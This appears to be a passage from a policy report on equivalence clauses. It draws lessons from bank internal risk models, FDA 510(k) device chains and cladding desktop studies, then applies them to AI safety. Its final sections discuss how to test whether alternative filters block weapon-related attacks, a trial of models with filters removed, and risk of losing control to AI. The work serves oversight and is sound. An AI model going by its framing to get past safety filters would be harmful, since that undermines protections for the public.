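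*R* represents how strongly borrowers' finances move together, and equals 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × *PD*). *A* adjusts for the length of the loan. For a loan with 2.5 years left, *A* is 1/(1 − 1.5*b*), where *b* = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln *PD*)².

The term beginning with N is the share of similar borrowers that would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. The formula subtracts *PD* because a bank should cover ordinary losses from the interest it charges and the money it sets aside.

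The table compares reported *PDs* of 1% and 0.5% for an unsecured loan of €1 million with two and a half years to run. It uses the simpler version of the approach, in which regulators fix *LGD* at 45% and the bank supplies only *PD*.

| | *PD* of 1% | *PD* of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| *R* | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Defaults in the very bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss beyond the ordinary level | 5.86% of the loan | 4.17% of the loan |
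| *A* | 1.260 | 1.334 |
| Required capital | €73,900 | €55,700 |

Halving the estimate of a borrower's probability of default reduces the required capital by about a quarter, although nothing about the borrower has changed. The reduction is larger for safer borrowers. It is about a third when the estimate falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, and about a fifth when it falls from 2% to 1%.

Supervisors would struggle to catch such an error. Most borrowers repay under either estimate, so the outcome of one loan is almost no evidence of which estimate is right. If a bank reports a 0.5% annual default probability on 1,000 such loans, it should expect five defaults in a year. If defaults were independent, ten or more would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. But defaults cluster in recessions, so the bank could plausibly blame a bad year.

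### What German banks reported

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 applied to use their own risk models, and these accounted for about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank could have some loans under the models and others under the fixed weights. The bank estimated default probabilities for both groups, but only the estimates for loans under the models affected its capital requirement.

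| Loans by the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks reported less risk on loans where a higher estimate would have raised their capital requirements, yet those loans defaulted more often. The financial crisis does not explain the difference, because in the same years the estimates that did not affect capital were about right or slightly too high. Differences between borrowers do not explain it either. When the same company had both kinds of loan in the same year, the risk estimates were 22% to 29% lower for the loans whose capital requirements depended on the banks' models.

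The error was largest for the borrowers that looked safest, where a lower estimate reduces required capital the most. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. The banks needed €1.90 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending in that group, but would have needed €6.10 based on actual default rates. Defaults also exceeded the estimates among the loans rated riskiest, by a factor of about 1.2. Honest but noisy estimates would not produce both gaps. They would be too low in the lowest quarter, because loans with underestimated risk would tend to fall there, but too high among the loans rated riskiest.

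Behn and colleagues calculate that banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for all the loans under the models if the requirements had been based on actual default rates instead of the banks' own estimates.

The study does not accuse the banks of fraud. The understatement came mainly from new loans. When an existing loan moved to the new system, its default estimate did not fall significantly, and a sudden drop would have attracted attention. A default estimate can include judgments about, for example, the quality of a company's management, and a lender may leave out bad news that the supervisor cannot see. Some of the understatement probably arose innocently, because each bank won business from the companies its model happened to overrate. But the banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew the risk was higher.

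The supervisors had approved all these models. They examined each one separately, with few defaults to judge it by, while the economists could pool results from 45 banks. Many banks ran more than 100 models each, and the supervisors did not see the interest rates that the economists used as a second measure of risk. Behn and colleagues doubt that hiring more supervisors, or having them write the models, would solve the problem, because banks would adapt their behavior to any model that set their capital requirements.

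### What US banks reported about the same loans

When several banks share a large loan, each estimates the same borrower's chance of default. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared these estimates across 15 very large banks from 2010 to 2013, using a US supervisory database with 14,870 such loans. They measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median for the same loan. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

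Banks with less capital reported less risk. For each percentage point by which a bank's capital ratio was lower, its default estimates averaged 0.07 percentage points lower, on loans whose typical estimate was about 0.7%. Over whole loan portfolios, the estimates of weakly and strongly capitalized banks differed by as much as one percentage point, enough to change the capital required for a typical loan by about a third.

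A bank's estimates moved with its own capital ratio from one quarter to the next, which would not happen if banks with little capital were just more relaxed about risk. The pattern was stronger for large loans, which matter more to the total, and for private companies, about which outsiders know less. The weakly capitalized banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged, as if they had priced their loans using information that they left out of their reports.

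Plosser and Santos did not compare the banks' estimates with actual defaults, so they cannot show which banks were right. Some of the banks were still testing the new system and did not yet use the estimates to set their capital. The German study did compare estimates with defaults, and its findings are consistent with those of Plosser and Santos despite the different country and methods.

### What the models do better

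Supporters of internal models argue, with good evidence, that fixed weights are a worse measure of risk and that banks' estimates differ partly because their loans and information differ. Even in the German study, the models that supervisors had approved were slightly better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default.

For a 2013 report, the Basel Committee had 32 large banks estimate the risk of the same governments, banks and companies. The banks ranked the borrowers in much the same order but disagreed about the level of risk. Measured against a 10% benchmark, this disagreement could raise or lower an outlying bank's capital ratio by up to two percentage points, though most banks were closer to the benchmark. The report also found that most of the variation in average risk weights between banks came from differences in what they owned.

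The Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) compared 35 banks' risk estimates with actual results for loans to individuals and small businesses. Averaged across the banks, the estimated default probabilities matched actual defaults reasonably well. The match was much looser at individual banks, partly because local conditions differed.

Lenders can also disagree about a loan's risk because they have different information. *Banking on Disagreement*, a study of US shared loans by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, links part of the disagreement to differences in models and part to private information or incentives. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large US banks often gave very different default estimates for the same loans, but only a few were consistently high or low.

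Random errors in a bank's risk estimates do little harm, because they partly cancel out over thousands of loans. Errors in one direction add up, and the German and US studies both found that the direction depended on what the bank stood to gain. The Committee's more reassuring results from 2016 concern small loans, which default often enough to give a bank plenty of data. The worst German errors were in the safest corporate loans, where defaults are rare. Banks' models therefore seem better at ranking risks than at measuring the absolute level of risk, which required capital depends on, and they seem weakest where defaults are too rare to correct them.

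### A limit on how far the models can go

The Basel Committee addressed this with an "output floor" in the final Basel III package of 2017. A bank may still use its own models, but its total risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5% of what the fixed-rule method would give. The package also raised the minimum default probability that a bank can report and tightened the rules on how banks make their estimates.

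If the €1 million loan in the example were the bank's only asset, the fixed rule would require €80,000 and the floor would be €58,000. The floor would prevent most of the reduction for a bank that reported a default probability of 0.05%, which would otherwise need only €15,700. It would have little effect on the bank that halved its estimate from 1% to 0.5%, whose requirement would fall from €73,900 to €58,000 instead of €55,700.

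The German figures imply that banks had roughly €1 trillion of unsecured loans under the models and needed about €46 billion of capital for them. Capital based on actual default rates would have been about €80 billion, much the same as under the fixed weights. By this estimate, a floor of 72.5% of the fixed-weight requirement, applied to those loans alone, would have raised the required capital to about €58 billion and closed about a third of the gap.

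The floor also requires a bank whose borrowers really do have a 0.05% chance of default to hold almost four times as much capital as its accurate model indicates. This gives the bank a reason to replace some of those loans with riskier ones, which is the problem that Basel II tried to solve.

Governments are adopting the floor at different speeds. The EU's began at 50% in January 2025, rose to 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. Until the end of 2032, however, a bank can count a loan to a company without an outside credit rating at 65% of its value in the floor calculation, instead of 100%, if it estimates the company's default probability at 0.5% or less. A bank can therefore use its own estimate to lower the floor that is meant to limit the effect of that estimate. In the example, the full floor falls to €37,700, so the bank that halved its estimate would be back at €55,700.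 In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority postponed its version of the rules to January 2027, with the full floor due in 2030.

The United States has had a stricter limit. Its largest banks calculate their capital requirements under both the fixed rule and their own models and must meet the higher one, as Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration* explains. That amounts to a floor of 100% of the fixed-rule requirement, so a model can raise a bank's requirement but never lower it.

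US regulators proposed a replacement on March 19, 2026, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026). It would use one set of calculations and allow internal models only for trading risks. Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* notes that the 72.5% floor would not apply to trading risks. Loans would not need a floor because banks could no longer use their own models for them. Risk.net's *US blows the floors off Basel III* reports that US regulators had fought hard to get the floors into the international agreement. It also reports that Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's former head of bank supervision, criticized the rule's departures from that agreement, and that his successor, Michelle Bowman, rejected "blind adherence" to global standards. Bowman told Congress on December 1 that she expected the Federal Reserve to adopt the final rules that month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

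A regulator writing any equivalence clause could copy the floor by allowing alternatives but limiting how far any of them could fall below the baseline rule, however convincing the applicant's evidence. The limit reduces the harm from a wrong approval even if reviewers get no better at spotting one, which matters most where failures are too rare to test the applicant's predictions. It works only if the applicant cannot influence it, as the EU's concession shows. Bank capital is also measured in euros, so 72.5% of the baseline requirement has a clear meaning. Most AI safeguards have no such unit, so a floor for them would probably have to be a particular precaution that no alternative could drop.

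## What happened where safety was judged by comparison with an approved product?

Regulators set a numerical baseline for banks, but the baseline for most medical devices sold in the United States is another device. In England, for years builders could justify an untested wall on a tower block by comparing it with walls that had passed a fire test. Comparing products is quick and cheap, and most products accepted this way have caused no serious harm. But a comparison can show only that the new product is about as safe as the old one, and small differences can add up when each product becomes the reference for the next.

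### The 510(k) route

In 1976 Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sort medical devices into three classes by risk. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) gives tongue depressors, powered wheelchairs and implantable pacemakers as examples of low, moderate and high risk. A high-risk device normally needs "premarket approval", which requires the manufacturer to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually from a clinical trial. A moderate-risk device normally needs only "510(k) clearance", named after a section of the law. Its manufacturer must show that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, called the predicate, and can often do so with laboratory tests.

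The new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. If its technology differs, the FDA can ask for evidence, including clinical studies, that the difference does not make it less safe or effective. The rule formally allows no loss of safety, as with workplace variances, but the baseline is the predicate's level of safety, whatever that is.

Congress intended the FDA's 510(k) route to be temporary, for use while the agency classified the devices already on sale, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). It became the main way for devices to reach the market. Between 2008 and 2017, the FDA cleared 28,246 devices through this route and gave premarket approval to 310.

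An Institute of Medicine committee that reviewed the route at the FDA's request pointed out that nobody had systematically assessed the individual devices on sale in 1976, to which all later comparisons trace back. Clearance therefore did not establish that a device was safe or effective. The committee also found that the FDA rarely rejected a comparison. About 15% of the moderate- and high-risk devices that received a decision in fiscal years 2005–2007 had new technological characteristics, and the FDA found 99.5% of those equivalent.

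*How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a 2012 review, reports that the FDA cleared 90% of 13,199 low- and moderate-risk device submissions from 2003 to 2007. That figure makes clearance look easier than it was, because it leaves out submissions that never reached a decision.

The committee objected that the available data could not show whether the devices were safe. It saw no public-health crisis, and thought decades of use gave some confidence in the oldest devices. It recommended replacing the route with one that evaluates safety and effectiveness throughout a device's life, but Congress has not done so.

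### How a chain drifts

Suppose the first device in a chain causes complications in 5% of patients, and each new device has a complication rate a tenth higher than its predicate's, a difference that nobody notices. The rate is 5.5% after one step and 10.7% after eight, so the regulator has accepted a device twice as risky as the first without ever approving a large increase.

With the usual statistical conventions (a 5% significance level and 80% power), a trial would need about 31,000 patients per device to distinguish 5% from 5.5%, but only about 350 per device to distinguish 5% from 10.7%. Drift is therefore very hard to detect between neighboring devices in the chain but easy to detect by comparison with the original, which the 510(k) route does not require. Researchers who run drug trials call the same problem "biocreep".

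Designs can also drift along a chain of clearances, because a manufacturer can cite several predicates, or parts of them, for one device. One example is the ASR XL, a DePuy hip implant with a metal ball and socket, which the FDA cleared in July 2008. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its ancestry through 95 earlier devices. The ball and socket shed metal debris as they rubbed together, which damaged the surrounding tissue. Registry data from England and Wales showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. DePuy recalled the ASR implants in 2010, after surgeons had put them into about 93,000 people worldwide.

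A trial lasting only a year or two might have missed the problem. Rita Redberg, one of the researchers who traced the ancestry, told UCSF (2013) that even premarket approval does not always involve a randomized trial. The FDA has required premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements since 2016.

Surgical meshes also reached the market through chains of comparison with earlier products. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* looked for the evidence behind 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two dated from before 1976, and the FDA's website had no summary for six others. The summaries for the other three mentioned laboratory tests but gave no results, and none contained clinical data.

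*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2018) explains that a device its manufacturer voluntarily recalled can still be a predicate unless the FDA formally removed it from the market or a court ruled against it. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined devices that had the most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates the researchers could identify, 56 had a predicate with a recall of the same class. Devices with such predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a serious recall as matched devices whose predicates had none. Some of that gap may reflect risky types of product, which would have more recalls however the FDA reviewed them, but it is large enough that a regulator should at least ask why an applicant chose a recalled predicate.

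A related study described by MedTech Dive found that devices citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81% more likely than average to be recalled. Devices citing older predicates were less likely to be recalled. An old predicate may therefore be a good reference if long use has exposed its faults and manufacturers have fixed them. According to Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023), citing several predicates was also associated with more recalls, perhaps because parts that are safe in separate devices can interact badly when combined.

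The FDA has tried to fix problems with the comparison route without replacing it. Since 2019 it has let manufacturers of some well-understood devices meet published performance criteria instead of testing against a predicate device. The criteria stay fixed, which prevents drift across successive comparisons. Draft guidance from 2023 advises manufacturers to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems.

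### The recall record

Critics of the 510(k) route often cite a finding that 80 of the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 (71%) involved devices the FDA had cleared this way. A high share is to be expected if nearly all devices take this route. Dubin and colleagues instead followed every device from 2008 to 2017 until the end of 2019.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
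| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled at least once | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Had a recall of the most serious class | 0.8% | 5.2% |

After allowing for time on the market, devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall rate of devices cleared by comparison, and 7.3 times the rate of the most serious recalls. The table is evidence that the FDA mostly sends the right devices down each route, and that the comparison route rarely leads to disaster. It is weaker evidence that comparison is a better safety check than a clinical trial, because devices that need premarket approval, such as pacemakers, are more dangerous when they fail than cleared devices such as wheelchairs, and the FDA monitors them more closely. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) reports similar figures for 3,194 cleared devices, of which 6.2% had a recall and 0.3% had one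 of the most serious class.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure because they depend on somebody noticing and reporting a fault. A device that works less well than its predecessors may never be recalled.

Defenders of the route can add that stricter review does not always predict trouble either. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported on a study of 193 high-risk devices with premarket approval, in which most features of the devices and their trials were not significantly associated with later recalls. The study concluded that regulators need to monitor devices after approval. Industry advocates also raise concerns about innovation. *Stifling Medical Device Innovation* (Pilot, 2011) argued that heavier regulation was driving research to Europe. The Institute of Medicine's committee agreed that the route was faster and cheaper than premarket approval, but it found no data that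 could show whether the savings had led to better devices.

### AI-enabled medical devices

*FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* reports that by June 2024 the FDA had authorized 950 AI-enabled devices, 924 of them through 510(k), by comparison with a device already on the market. Among 717 radiology devices with documents to examine, manufacturers had tested only 33 prospectively, on new cases as they arose rather than on stored data.

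*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) found that more than a third of the AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 descend from products with no AI in them. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found a similar share for 2024, when 50 of the 141 different predicates were not AI devices. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, a 2026 review of intensive-care products, identified three whose predicates were meant for different conditions, parts of the body and types of image.

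The median predicate in 2024 had been on the market for only 2.2 years. At that pace, a chain of predicates can add four or five generations in a decade, and faults in each predicate have little time to appear before another device relies on it.

The speed of the 510(k) route is an advantage for software that changes this quickly. In 2024 the median 510(k) review took 151 days, compared with 372 days for "De Novo" requests, which are for moderate-risk devices with no suitable predicate. The difference is partly because De Novo devices are newer in kind and raise harder questions. The FDA also lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes to its algorithm and then make those changes without a new application, but only 28 of the 168 AI devices it authorized in 2024 had such a plan.

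*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, some of them many times. About 43% of the 182 recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. The study could not show that missing validation caused the recalls, but a modest trial might catch faults that appear within a year. Lee and colleagues suggest that clearances should lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data, which would make a finding of equivalence provisional.

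### Cladding and the desktop study

English building regulations require a building's outside walls to resist the spread of fire adequately, given the building's height, use and position. For buildings with a floor 18 meters or more above the ground, government guidance used to offer two main ways to comply. Builders could use insulation of limited combustibility, or have a laboratory build a full-scale section of the whole wall and light a large fire at its base. The wall failed if, for example, the temperature five meters above the fire opening stayed more than 600°C above its starting level for at least 30 seconds within the first 15 minutes.

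Each test was expensive and covered one combination of panels, insulation, barriers and fixings. In 2014 the Building Control Alliance, which represented building inspectors, issued guidance that accepted a "desktop study" in place of a test. A fire specialist looked at tests of other walls and gave an opinion on whether the proposed wall would have passed.

Tests the government commissioned in 2017 show how such reasoning can fail. Aluminum panels with a fire-retardant core passed when the insulation behind them was stone wool. A plastic foam insulation passed behind panels with an even less combustible core, but failed behind the fire-retardant panels. A specialist who had seen only the two passes could easily have approved the combination that failed.

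The government ordered those tests because a fire in June 2017 killed 72 people at Grenfell Tower, a 24-story block of flats in London. A recent refurbishment had covered the tower in aluminum panels with a polyethylene core, over plastic foam. Nobody had tested that wall at full scale or produced a desktop study of it.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found "systematic dishonesty" among the firms that made and sold the panels and insulation. It also blamed the designers, the contractors and the government, which had known since a 2001 test that such panels burned violently. It also found that two manufacturers had used test results to sell insulation for walls that differed from those tested. Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, passed a full-scale test in 2014 on a wall with cement-based panels and added fire-resisting boards, then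 marketed the foam for tall buildings without disclosing the boards. Kingspan, which made a small part of the insulation, relied on one 2005 test to sell its foam for tall buildings, although a result applies only to the wall tested and the company had since changed the foam.

Grenfell is strong evidence that people will apply a test result to products that were never tested, especially when the seller describes the test, but it is only weak evidence about desktop studies, since a competent one might have shown that the wall was unsafe.

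The government responded by restoring a prescriptive rule for the most dangerous cases. Since December 2018 it has banned combustible materials in the outside walls of new residential blocks with a floor at least 18 meters up, with a few exceptions for minor components. For these buildings, a good fire test result no longer earns an exemption. In 2022 the government extended the ban to hotels and prohibited polyethylene-core panels of this kind on new buildings of any height. Other buildings can still qualify through the full-scale test. The guidance now allows an opinion in place of a test only where relevant test evidence exists, and a 2019 British Standard limits how far a result from one wall can apply to another.

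New Zealand's leaky homes failed more slowly. Under the country's performance-based code, builders could propose an "alternative solution" if the local council had reasonable grounds to think it would work. On many houses, builders fixed plaster-like cladding directly to untreated timber frames, leaving no gap for water to drain. Councils that had accepted the design once had a reason to accept it again, and the rot took years to show. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected (range 22,000 to 89,000) and that repairs would cost NZ$11.3 billion.

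### Could the EU's test for AI models drift?

The EU code's "similarly safe or safer" test relies less on comparison than 510(k) does. A device cleared through 510(k) may never undergo its own safety assessment, whereas a developer using the EU test must still judge the new model's risks against the developer's own acceptance criteria and mainly avoids outside checks. A chain of comparisons would therefore weaken the evidence for each model without formally lowering the standard, although the developer writes that standard.

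A chain of comparisons can form if a model that skipped outside evaluation still counts as having completed the full assessment process that the code requires of newer reference models. Suppose a developer skips outside evaluation for model B because it resembles model A. If B does not count as having completed the full process, the developer cannot use it as the reference for model C, and every comparison goes back to a model that outsiders had a chance to test.

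The chapter by Samwald and colleagues partly supports that reading. If A loses its status as a safe reference and the developer finds no substitute, the developer must complete the parts of the full process from which B was exempt, which implies that it had not already done so.

Other passages imply the opposite. The chapter requires the full process before every model's release, so B must have completed it in some sense, or its release would have broken the code. The duty to use outside evaluators also has its own exception for similarly safe models. On this view, B met every requirement that applied to it and can serve as the reference for C. C could then serve as the reference for D, with a "minor" increase in ability at each step.

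The stricter reading is probably right, because the chapter tells readers to interpret it in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. But developers apply the test themselves, and the looser reading saves them money. Adding one sentence to the chapter would settle the matter, by stating that a model that relied on a comparison for a given risk cannot be the reference for that risk.

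The exception for reference models released before July 2025 has the same flaw as the 510(k) route's starting point, since neither those models nor the devices of 1976 needed a full assessment. The consequences depend on whether a model exempted by comparison can serve as a reference for later ones. If it cannot, fewer new models will qualify over time, because they will soon outscore the old ones and fail the comparison. The devices of 1976 continued to support new clearances because each device cleared by comparison could become a predicate for others. Mersilene, a surgical mesh from before 1976, had 183 descendants.

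The deadline for bringing older models into line with the AI Act is August 2027. Any still on sale after that should have had a proper assessment, so the exception would mostly benefit developers whose reference model never had one. The AI Office could ask for the exception to end at the deadline.

The EU test is stricter than the 510(k) route about references that turn out to be unsafe, since under 510(k) a recalled hip implant could remain a predicate. But if model A loses its status as a reference, the code's rule covers only model B, which relied on A, and does not mention any model that relied on B.

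The code also avoids the mistake manufacturers made when they applied a cladding test result to the same panel with different insulation. Its glossary specifies that a comparison covers a single version of each model, and it counts the same model with different tools as a different version. A developer that gives B access to a laboratory robot after the comparison therefore needs to do a new comparison that includes the robot.

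## Can a frontier developer prove that its alternative is as safe?

A frontier developer can sometimes prove that one safeguard works as well as another, but it cannot yet prove that two whole safety programs leave the same chance of a catastrophe, because nobody can measure that chance under either program.

Proving equivalence requires establishing the risk under the baseline rule and under the alternative program, and showing that the difference falls within the equivalence margin. The tunnel contractor Ballard did this with published counts of decompression illness. Drug companies do it routinely, and their methods give an idea of how much evidence an AI developer would need.

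### Why "no significant difference" proves little

A company testing a new drug often cannot compare it with a placebo, because some patients would then go without a treatment that works. Instead, the company runs a non-inferiority trial, which compares the new drug with an existing one and tries to show that the new one is not worse by more than a set margin.

In an ordinary trial, researchers assume that two treatments are equally good and look for evidence against that. In a non-inferiority trial, they assume that the new treatment is worse by at least a set margin, so the company has to produce evidence that it isn't. Under the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the company calculates a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. The new treatment passes only if nothing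 in that range would make it worse by the margin or more. A treatment that is worse by exactly the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing.

Suppose a rule requires every developer to use a particular filter to block requests for help with weapons, and one developer wants to use its own. Testers attack both filters equally often and count the attacks that get through. The equivalence margin is one percentage point.

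| Attacks on each filter | Got past the required filter | Got past the alternative | How much worse the alternative could be (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 6 | −1.4 to 9.4 points | Not proved |
| 1,000 | 20 | 60 | 2.3 to 5.7 points | Worse |
| 10,000 | 200 | 200 | −0.4 to 0.4 points | Equivalent |

In the first row, the alternative lets through three times as many attacks, but an ordinary test would find no significant difference because luck could easily explain a gap of four attacks. The developer could truthfully report that result even though its filter might be nine points worse. With ten times as many attacks, the same difference in rates would be clear. A company trying to show that its drug beats a placebo has a reason to pay for a large trial, but a developer that only has to report "no significant difference" benefits from a small one.

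Researchers often mistake the lack of a significant difference for proof of equivalence. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical studies from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed it because an ordinary test had found no significant difference. Only 23% of the 88 used a suitable test with a margin set in advance.

A margin of zero causes the opposite problem, because a filter exactly as good as the required one would have only a 2.5% chance of passing. The whole interval would have to lie on the better side of zero. OSHA avoids this by requiring only that equal safety be more likely than not. A legislature that combined a zero margin with the drug regulators' standard of proof would in effect require every alternative to be better than what the rule requires.

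The test must also be able to detect a difference. The European Medicines Agency warns that an insensitive trial makes two treatments look more alike than they are. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) notes that two drugs can perform alike because neither works, so the company must have good evidence of what the older drug achieves. Similarly, matching a required filter is little evidence of safety if nobody knows whether that filter stops serious attackers.

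### A trial with 153 novices

The best public experiment on AI and dangerous biology illustrates how hard it is to prove equivalence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. It randomly assigned them access to either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology removed.

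Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This does not show that the models added no danger, because the ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models may have cut the success rate from 6.6% to about a quarter of that, or raised it to about 17%.

Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect a benefit from AI and did not claim equivalence. They planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If a regulator had set the equivalence margin at 1.5 times the internet-only success rate, the trial would have failed to prove equivalence. With success this rare, a trial would need about 2,700 people to have an 80% chance of proving equivalence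 within that margin, even if AI made no difference.

The other results suggest the models helped somewhat. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people with AI than without it got through, and 69% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

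A developer seeking an exemption would need a more demanding trial than the one Hong and colleagues ran. They compared AI with no AI, but the developer would have to compare its model under the required safeguard with its model under an alternative one. That difference would probably be smaller, and smaller differences take more participants to detect. Hong and colleagues also published their results six months after the last session, by which time the models their participants had used were no longer the most capable.

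### Events too rare to count

Some tests should produce no failures. After *n* trials without one, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This "rule of three" comes from setting the probability of *n* successes in a row, (1 − *p*)^*n*, equal to 5% and solving for *p*, the probability that each trial fails. Showing that a filter fails less than once in 1,000 attacks therefore takes about 3,000 attacks without a failure. If one of those attacks gets through, the upper limit rises to about one in 630.

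The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand rewordings of one attack are closer to one trial than to 3,000 independent ones. Even a true failure rate of one in 1,000 may be too high, because a patient attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

Nobody can test the chance of a catastrophe this way. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a limit of one in 10 million per year on the chance that a system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. By the rule of three, confirming that from experience would take about 30 million years without such an event. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a looser limit of about 1% a month on each company's risk of irreversibly losing control to AI. Confirming even that would take 25 years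 without a loss of control, and a single failure would be irreversible.

An equivalence test requires comparing two risks, which can be easier than measuring either one. Let *N* be the number of serious attempts each year to misuse a model, *f* the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, and *h* the chance that a successful attempt leads to a catastrophe. The yearly risk is roughly *N* × *f* × *h*. Nobody knows *N* or *h* with any precision. But if the alternative program changes only *f*, then *N* and *h* cancel, and the alternative is as safe as the baseline whenever its *f* is no higher. Testers can measure *f* by attacking the safeguards.

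The cancellation fails if the alternative changes anything else. A developer that replaced identity checks with a stronger filter would probably attract more attackers, which would raise *N*. The argument therefore works when a developer swaps one safeguard for another of the same kind, and it gets weaker as the developer changes more of its program.

### Simulation: the methane example

The EPA has had to compare programs whose total effect it could not measure. US oil and gas companies must search for methane leaks, and the standard method at many sites is a regular survey with an infrared camera. Some companies wanted to use aircraft and other technologies that cover more sites faster but miss small leaks. Measuring total emissions from thousands of sites under each method would have been impractical, so the EPA used a computer simulation to compare them for its 2024 methane rule.

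The program simulates sites with leaks whose sizes match field measurements. It models an inspection method with a given sensitivity and schedule, closes the leaks that the method would find, and adds up the escaped gas. Analysts run it many times for each method and compare the totals. The EPA turned the results into a table showing how often a company must survey, depending on the sensitivity of its technology. Companies using an approved technology could follow the table without proving equivalence themselves.

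The answer depends on the data that go into the simulation. Suppose a camera survey every three months finds every leak, so that a leak lasts a month and a half on average. An alternative program uses monthly aircraft flights, which find only large leaks, and an annual camera survey, which catches the small ones. Large leaks then last half a month on average, and small ones last six months. If large leaks account for 90% of the escaping gas, 30% less gas escapes under the aircraft program than under the quarterly surveys. If they account for 70%, 43% more escapes. The two programs are equal at about 82%.

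The EPA could draw on years of leak measurements. An AI regulator would need comparable data on how often people attempt serious misuse and how much a model's help matters to them, and almost none exists. A simulation would still help find the assumption that determines the result. In the EPA's case that is the share of large leaks, and for AI misuse it might be how many attackers are skilled enough to defeat either safeguard.

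### Capability evaluations

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties if its model is plainly incapable of causing serious harm. SB 1047's deleted exemption relied on this argument, and so does the EU's comparison between a new model and an older one. Evaluators give the model difficult tasks and check whether its abilities stay below a dangerous level.

Proving that an alternative is as safe gets harder as models improve. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in August that its models may significantly help people trying to build weapons, though it judged them to be below its threshold for novel weapons. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as admitting that its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer detect increases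 in its models' abilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

Like an insensitive drug trial, an evaluation that has become too easy for a model can miss real differences. If an old model and a new one both score 98%, they look equivalent however much they differ. An equivalence clause that relied on benchmark scores would therefore need to exclude any benchmark on which the baseline model already scored close to the maximum.

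Evaluators also have little time. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested it on five tasks over ten business days to learn whether it would dramatically speed up Anthropic's own research. METR stated that it did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds or to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends).

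### A short safety case

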